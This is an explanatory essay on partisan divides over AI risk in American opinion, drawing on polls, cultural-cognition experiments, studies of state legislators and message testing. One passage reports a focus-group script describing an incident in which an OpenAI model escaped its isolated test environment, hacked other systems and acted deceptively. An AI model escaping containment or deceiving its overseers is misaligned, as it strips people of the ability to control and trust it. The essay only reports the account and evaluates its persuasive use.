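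Every row in the table comes from a different question, so the rise in the gap from 1 point to 24 in little more than a year can't be read as a trend. Only repeated questions can show a trend, and the two about people's worries show much smaller movements. In Pew's, a Republican lead in concern disappeared, and in Gallup's, a gap of about 4 points opened. The Washington Times (2026) reports a third repeated measure, OpenAI's reputation score, which was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic's score differed by only 1 point between the parties in 2026, so views of one AI company are not a reliable guide to views of AI.

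Together, the repeated questions suggest that Democrats have become more worried relative to Republicans since about 2021. They don't show whether the 24-point gap is new, because nobody asked the same kind of sample the September question in earlier years and reported the results by party.

### How the polls can all be right

The size of the party gap in a poll depends partly on the cutoff between answers. Suppose that 80% of each party think the risks of AI are at least somewhat serious, including 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans who think they are "very serious". The parties are then 24 points apart on "very serious" but level on "at least somewhat serious". Pew asks about the balance between concern and excitement, so its question can also miss a difference in how strongly people feel.

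The polls also cover different harms. A worker who thinks her own job is safe for five years but worries about her husband's would answer "no" in the Gallup panel and "yes" in the June survey. Neither question measures whether she expects people to lose control of AI. In an AP-NORC poll of October 2026 that covered the pace of AI and control over it, people in both parties were worried.

Support for regulating AI is distinct from concern about its risks. In the 2021 survey by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, conservatives were less supportive than liberals of both the use of AI and government regulation of it, so a conservative could appear more worried than a liberal on one question and less worried on the other. In a survey reported in News Times' *AI job loss scare looms over American politics* (2026), nearly two-thirds of respondents, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans,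 said that the government had done too little to regulate AI. Brookings reports that a University of Pennsylvania survey found similar demand for regulation in both parties but a stronger preference for intervention among Democrats.

People who agree that the government should do more about AI may disagree when a survey question includes a downside. Someone who fears that AI is moving too fast may still oppose slowing it down if told that this would mean falling behind China. Their answer then depends on their views about China as well as AI, so a party gap on such a question could come entirely from different views about China.

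Americans did not clearly prefer either party on AI in the spring of 2026. In an NBC News poll that March, cited by Fortune (2026), 20% said Republicans would do a better job of governing AI and 19% said Democrats would. Some other divisions are as wide as those between the parties. Semafor's *AI exacerbates class divide, progressive poll shows* reports that about 40% of workers earning $100,000 or more expected AI to improve their jobs, compared with 19% of those earning under $50,000.

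Americans appear far more divided by party over climate change than over AI. In a 2022 Pew survey, 78% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans called climate change a major threat to the country, a gap of 55 points. The widest AI gap in the table is less than half of that. The questions were worded differently, so the comparison is rough, but only a very large wording effect could account for the difference. Party and ideology also explained far more of the variation in perceived climate risk in Kahan's 2010 survey than conservatism explained of the variation in people's comfort with AI in Castelo and Ward's first study.

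### Different values or different forecasts?

On a rival account, people disagree about AI because they expect it to have different effects, not because they want different kinds of society. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) investigated the source of disagreement by analysing eight years of interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. They used language models to break each guest's argument into its premises, including unstated ones, and to compare optimists with pessimists. They then counted the root disagreements, those that would remain if the others were resolved.

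Only 11% of root disagreements over whether AI threatens human existence were about values, while 40% were about causes and 26% about forecasts. On jobs, 7% were about values, 48% about forecasts and 38% about causes. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks superintelligent AI can't be controlled. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Values seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companions, where guests disagreed about what counts as a real relationship, but there were too few of these arguments for a firm conclusion.

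Koçak and colleagues say that explanations based on worldviews and moral values would not predict this pattern. That seems wrong, at least for Kahan's thesis, which centrally claims that conflicts of value show up as disagreements about facts and causes. If someone broke the gun debate into premises, most of the disagreements would probably be causal there too. Testing whether people's values predict which causal story they believe would separate the two accounts, but the podcast guests didn't fill in a worldview questionnaire. The guests are also a poor guide to the public, since many have spent years thinking about AI.

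Borwein, Magistro, Alvarez and two co-authors asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians how they thought AI would affect prices, wages, hiring and product quality. In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, they report that a significant share saw AI as a threat that would harm consumers and replace workers' skills, and that these beliefs already divided voters along party lines. This suggests that causal beliefs and political loyalties go together, which is consistent with both accounts, but it doesn't show which comes first. Voters might adopt their party's view of AI, or people who expect to lose their jobs might be drawn to a particular party.

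The survey was published in 2026 but took place in November 2023, according to Magistro (2026) in *Mapping the Mindsets*, so it can't explain gaps that opened later. She adds that people who expect AI to replace workers are more likely to support immigration restrictions, automation taxes and heavy regulation of AI. In American politics, support for the first comes mostly from the right and support for the other two mostly from the left, so this group doesn't fit neatly into either party. People with a more hopeful view prefer help with adapting, such as retraining, according to Dolan (2026) in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*.

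Forecasts about jobs can at least be checked against what happens. If Democrats and Republicans disagree because they hold different causal beliefs, good evidence about employment should bring them closer together, but if identity drives the disagreement, they should interpret the same figures differently.

### Knowledge of AI

On climate change, opposed groups are furthest apart among people who know the most science. If AI had become the same kind of issue, the party gap should be wider among people who know more about AI. None of the surveys described here reports a test of this. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues asked people how familiar they were with AI, but did not examine whether familiarity changed the effect of party or values.

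They did survey 425 graduate students who had just finished a course on AI. In general, the four values affected the students' support for AI in the same direction as the public's. The exception was autonomous weapons, which egalitarians in the public supported more than others did, while egalitarian students supported them less. Perhaps people have to learn about a technology before they connect it with their values. But this part of the analysis was exploratory, and the students differed from the public in almost every other way. They were younger, richer, more liberal and mostly male.

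A proper test of whether the party gap is wider among well-informed people would need factual questions about AI, because people are poor judges of how much they know. It would also need to control for occupation. Gadget Review's *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans* notes that college graduates use AI more and worry more about losing work to it. More than half of the Democrats in the Gallup panel had a degree, compared with 30% of the Republicans. A wider gap might therefore mean only that well-informed Democrats more often have jobs that AI can do.

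## What could make AI risk a partisan issue, and could that be prevented?

Most risks never divide people along political lines. *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment* gives the examples of power lines, mobile phones and the side effects of antibiotics, and calls disputes like the one over climate change "pathological" exceptions. People usually find out what experts think, much as they find a good doctor or mechanic, and go along with it. This breaks down when a question acquires an antagonistic meaning, so that people's answers show whose side they are on. On this view, whether AI becomes a partisan issue depends a lot on how people come across it, and is not settled by anything about AI itself.

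### GM food and the HPV vaccine

Large companies sell genetically modified (GM) food and environmental groups campaign against it, yet Kahan wrote in a post on the Cultural Cognition Project blog that ordinary Americans have no opinion about GM food and simply eat a great deal of it. He thinks surveys asking whether they fear it don't measure real public opinion. In another post on the blog, he reported that partisans who know more science are mildly less concerned about GM food but further apart on climate change. His warning about surveys probably applies to some AI polls too, because many respondents may never have thought about human extinction before a pollster asked about it.

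The vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cervical cancer, had a much worse introduction. Its manufacturer, Merck, applied for fast-track approval, which was open only to products against a "serious disease". Researchers had linked HPV to such a disease only in women, so regulators approved the vaccine only for them. Proposals to require it for girls entering middle school soon followed. According to the Cultural Cognition Project blog, religious conservatives and other opponents disputed its effectiveness and warned of hidden side effects.

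Kahan and Landrum (2017), in *A Tale of Two Vaccines*, compare the HPV vaccine with the vaccine against hepatitis B, another virus that causes cancer and can spread through sex. Health officials had added the hepatitis B vaccine to the school schedule through the same quiet administrative process as every other compulsory childhood vaccine, and 90% to 95% of children were getting it at the time of the HPV dispute. Kahan and Landrum blame Merck's decisions for moving the HPV vaccine into state legislatures, where a partisan fight was predictable.

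The two vaccines are similar enough for a good comparison, but they are only one pair, and they differed in more than how they were approved. Some parents might have objected to a vaccine only for girls, against an infection they associated with sex, no matter which officials introduced it.

### The nanotechnology experiment

Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, tested whether people can polarise over a new technology even when they are introduced to it with balanced information. They surveyed 1,862 Americans in December 2006, when more than 80% of people had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. About 1,500 participants read only a short definition. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph on possible benefits, such as better treatments and cheaper energy, and one on possible risks, such as harm from breathing in tiny particles.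 Everyone then compared the risks with the benefits on a four-point scale, where 4 meant the benefits greatly outweighed the risks.

| Worldview | Definition only | Balanced information | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualist | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarian | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |
| Hierarchical communitarian | 2.63 | 2.47 | −0.16 |
| Egalitarian individualist | 2.56 | 2.60 | +0.04 |

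The information barely changed the overall average (2.66 without it, 2.65 with it) but separated the groups. Egalitarian communitarians were only 0.08 points more favourable than hierarchical individualists without the information, but 0.24 points less favourable with it. Individualism seems to have mattered more than hierarchy, since hierarchical communitarians moved towards seeing risk, just as egalitarian communitarians did.

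The experiment also undermined the idea that learning about a new technology makes people like it. Among participants who read only the definition, 81% of those already familiar with nanotechnology thought the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 47% of the rest. But giving people information didn't make them more favourable on average. Kahan and colleagues concluded that individualists were more inclined both to like the technology and to read about it. The published version, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), calls the results strong evidence for cultural cognition. That seems a little overstated for a swing of about a third of a point, with around 350 informed participants spread over four groups. Nanotechnology also never became a partisan issue in the United States, so polarisation in an experiment doesn't show that a public dispute will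 follow.

If the result holds for AI, hierarchical individualists will grow more relaxed and egalitarian communitarians more worried as they hear about its risks and benefits, even if no politician takes a side. One reason to doubt this is that people already use AI. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) reports that nearly half of Americans viewed AI favourably in October and that even more used it every week. Someone whose chatbot plans good meals but invents legal cases has her own evidence about AI, and she bears the consequences if she misjudges it. But using AI doesn't necessarily make people approve of it. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans were using AI more while their views of it were getting worse.

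People learn a lot from everyday use about whether AI is helpful, but almost nothing about whether a future system could escape human control. On that question most people depend on what others tell them, as the nanotechnology participants did. The parallel with nanotechnology is therefore probably weak for ordinary uses of AI and much closer for catastrophic risks. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) breaks down Americans' attitudes by party and by how much they use AI. Combining the two breakdowns would show whether heavy users are less divided by party.

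### Do voters just follow their leaders?

A rival explanation gives values a much smaller role. Most people have little time for policy, so they look for an elite cue, a signal from a party leader or other prominent figure about which position supporters should hold. The political scientist John Zaller set out an influential version in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). People who follow politics closely hear more of what their leaders say, so they agree with one another when leaders agree and divide most sharply when leaders divide. This could explain why the best-informed Americans are furthest apart on climate change without assuming that they are protecting an identity.

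Geoffrey Cohen, who also worked on the nanotechnology experiment, published the best-known test of how parties influence people's policy views in 2003. He found that students judged a welfare policy largely by which party supposedly backed it, even when its content went against their ideology.

The two accounts overlap, since a party leader can also give an issue its cultural meaning. They differ over how far values limit what leaders can persuade supporters to believe. Suppose a Republican president who had championed AI began warning about it. If leaders' cues matter more, most Republicans should become more worried within months, starting with those who follow the news. If worldviews matter more, hierarchical individualists should resist the warning, and Republicans with different worldviews should disagree even when their leaders are united.

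The cleanest test for AI would show people the same policy with a Democratic label, a Republican label or no label, and measure their worldviews as well as their party. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* describes a test of messages from prominent people with strong opinions on AI. But different speakers make different arguments, so such a test can't separate the speaker's influence from the argument's.

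### How state legislators began to divide

The elite-cue account has to explain why leaders take opposite sides in the first place. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied an early stage of this process by inviting 7,355 state legislators to complete a survey in December 2021. Only 129 legislative offices (about 2%) did so, and Republicans were over-represented, so the results are a rough guide at best.

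The two parties agreed on general questions. About two-thirds of legislators (65%) wanted to start regulating AI immediately rather than wait, with no significant party difference, and 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans considered its social and ethical risks a major concern. They disagreed about what to do. Among Democrats, 67% chose formal government regulation, compared with only 38% of Republicans, most of whom preferred lighter oversight. The gap between the parties also varied by use. About 30% in each party thought the risks of driverless vehicles outweighed the benefits, but 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the same of police use of AI.

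Jacobson and her co-authors identify four "partisan triggers":

- how people define the problem
- which policy tools they propose
- who takes part in the debate
- which existing area of policy AI becomes attached to

In 2019, supporters of an Idaho bill on software that assesses defendants before trial argued that such software could be racially biased. Opponents disputed this, so the supporters emphasised transparency instead and dropped a requirement to show that the tools were free from bias. The Republican-dominated legislature then passed the bill unanimously.

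In 2021, Colorado legislators passed a bill on insurers' use of AI on a party-line vote. The debate was about racial discrimination, with insurance associations on one side and civil rights and consumer groups on the other, and no academics testified. A year later, six academics supported a bill to limit facial recognition in schools and policing, and some Republicans voted for it. This is consistent with the idea that familiar opponents and an already divisive subject make legislators split along party lines. But the bills also differed in content and in the industries they affected, and Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that passed.

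### Mixed signals in 2025 and 2026

National leaders have not given voters two clear party positions. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a measure blocking states from enforcing their own AI laws from a budget bill. Republican senator Ted Cruz had championed the idea, while fellow Republicans Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn opposed it. President Trump pursued the same aim by executive order that December. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that in June only 16% of likely voters favoured overriding state laws, the lowest support for any proposal in the survey.

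According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), Trump has also opposed slowing AI development, arguing that China would gain an advantage, while some leaders of AI companies have called for a slowdown. This complicates any account that puts business and Republicans on one side and regulators and Democrats on the other.

Campaign money doesn't follow party lines neatly either. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments to support candidates favourable to the industry. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Both groups work with candidates from both parties. If that continues, the main conflict over AI could be within the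 parties rather than between them.

Republican voters only partly support Trump on AI. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a September survey of 1,007 likely voters, 77% of Republicans approved of his performance as president but only 40% approved of his AI policy, with another 42% unsure. Asked what mattered most about AI, 73% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats chose safety over innovation, a small gap for an issue on which the president has taken such a strong position. The gap was larger on the speed of development. Fortune reports that about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

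Republicans were even less inclined to welcome AI data centres. *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (UMass Poll, 2026) reports that Republicans opposed having one in their own community by 52% to 18%. Among Trump's strongest supporters, 42% were opposed and 25% in favour. Residents would have to live with the noise and the electricity bills, so they have good reason to judge a data centre on its merits, whatever their party's position.

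This evidence doesn't show whether values or party leaders shape opinion on AI risk, because the two accounts currently make mostly the same predictions. Hierarchical individualists tend to be Republicans and to welcome new technology, and President Trump promotes AI, so Republicans' greater optimism could come from their values or from his leadership. It would help to have a poll that measured worldview within each party, or to see how opinion moved if Trump changed his position.

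Voters still had no clear preference between the parties on AI by the autumn. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that in September's New York Times/Siena poll, 42% trusted Republicans more on AI and 40% trusted Democrats more, a difference within the margin of error. AI was the only issue in the poll on which Republicans were ahead. They led by 14 points among men but trailed by 6 among women and by 32 among people under 30. In April, Fox News (2026) had reported a Democratic lead of 51% to 46%, also within the margin of error. Navigator Research found a small Democratic advantage in October, but many people were unsure or trusted neither party. Rothschild adds that the parties' positions keep changing and that Democrats have no common plan, so voters who want to follow their party may not know where it stands.

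### Making risk evidence easier to accept

If people reject evidence because of what accepting it would mean, changing that meaning might make them more willing to accept it. Kahan's team tested this in the geoengineering experiment, with about 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in England. One group first read a news story in which scientists called for stricter limits on emissions. Another read a version in which the scientists called for geoengineering, meaning large-scale technology to counteract warming, and a control group read about the funding of traffic lights. All of them then read an article saying that carbon dioxide would remain in the atmosphere longer than scientists had thought. The team expected hierarchical individualists to accept the climate evidence more easily when it came with a solution that celebrated human ingenuity.

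Hierarchical individualists found the evidence more credible after the geoengineering story than after the emissions story, by 0.17 on the researchers' scale, while egalitarian communitarians found it less credible, by 0.20. This narrowed the gap between the two groups, but more than half of the narrowing came from egalitarian communitarians becoming more sceptical. The gap was also no smaller than in the control group, and the gap in beliefs about climate risk itself did not change significantly.

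The paper replies that real life has no control group, because people always hear about climate science alongside some proposal. That is a fair point, but the experiment shows only that a congenial solution can avoid adding to polarisation, not that it can remove polarisation that already exists. For AI, the equivalent might be to present safety as an engineering achievement instead of a reason for more government. Castelo and Ward tried to win over conservatives by changing the moral argument and failed, which suggests keeping expectations low.

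Another proposal is to use messengers from different groups, so that no position seems to belong to one side. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues argue for this in *Biased Assimilation, Polarization, and Cultural Credibility*, based on a second nanotechnology experiment. The approach should work under either account, since a trusted conservative who warns about AI both signals that the warning is compatible with conservative values and gives other conservatives a cue to follow. The difficulty is finding messengers whom people trust on AI.

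The lesson of the HPV vaccine would be to keep party labels off factual claims. A government laboratory that routinely tested AI systems and published the results might attract less suspicion than a politician who quoted those results in a campaign. Kahan and Landrum want institutions to deliberately protect the conditions for communicating science as part of their work. Nobody has shown that this would succeed with AI, and it can't stop politicians from taking up the results. It is probably easier to do before an issue becomes partisan.

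### Testing messages about AI risk

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show their reaction as they listen. The first script cited warnings about catastrophe from three people who run AI companies: Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't, even though Musk had spent heavily to elect Trump in 2024.

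For the August groups, the firm replaced the warnings with an account of a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In this account, an OpenAI model escaped its isolated test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Its full argument moved from current problems such as job losses to future dangers and then to specific safeguards, and the firm says this worked with people of both ideologies. Conservatives accepted specific rules more readily than "more regulation" in general.

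*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that people respond badly to warnings of extinction because they avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and struggle with dangers unconnected to their own lives. For these reasons, a real incident might work better than such warnings.

The Engagious summary gives no sample size or numerical results and doesn't identify who commissioned the research. It calls the case for regulation "pro-safety" and the case against it "opposition", which suggests that the aim was to find effective arguments for safeguards. The firm changed other parts of the script between rounds and had no comparison group, so the incident may not have caused all of the improvement. It also measured only immediate reactions and didn't ask participants for their views a month later, after they had heard the other side. Even a lasting effect wouldn't necessarily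 reduce polarisation, because a message could raise concern equally on both sides without narrowing the gap between them.

### What avoiding conflict can hide

The parties sometimes only appear to agree. Jacobson and colleagues warn of a "pseudo-consensus" on weak rules, which Republicans may support because they legitimise a use of AI at little cost to business, and Democrats because they hope to strengthen them later. In Illinois, both parties backed a 2019 law requiring employers to tell job applicants when AI would review their video interviews. One Democrat objected that notification might do nothing about racial discrimination while helping employers justify using the software. Two years later, some Republicans voted against a proposal to make some employers report the race of applicants and hires. Idaho's unanimous vote was likewise for a weaker bill, without the requirement to show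 that the tools were unbiased.

Some of the disagreement about AI also comes from people wanting different things. Fortune reports that Republicans give higher priority to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats to limiting environmental damage. A worker who may lose her job also has different interests from a shareholder who would profit. Better evidence about AI won't settle how to weigh these aims. In a July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), Americans thought that 57% of the focus in policy debates should be on science and 42% on the public's values, so a campaign that avoided values would omit something people want discussed.

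In their geoengineering paper, Kahan and his co-authors write that the aim is to remove antagonistic meanings from public debate, not to make people agree or stop them criticising the science. People could then argue about which risks are worth taking without also disagreeing about what the risks are. Those two questions are harder to separate for AI than for vaccines or the climate, because experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Someone would have to decide which claims count as established facts, and that decision could easily become partisan too.
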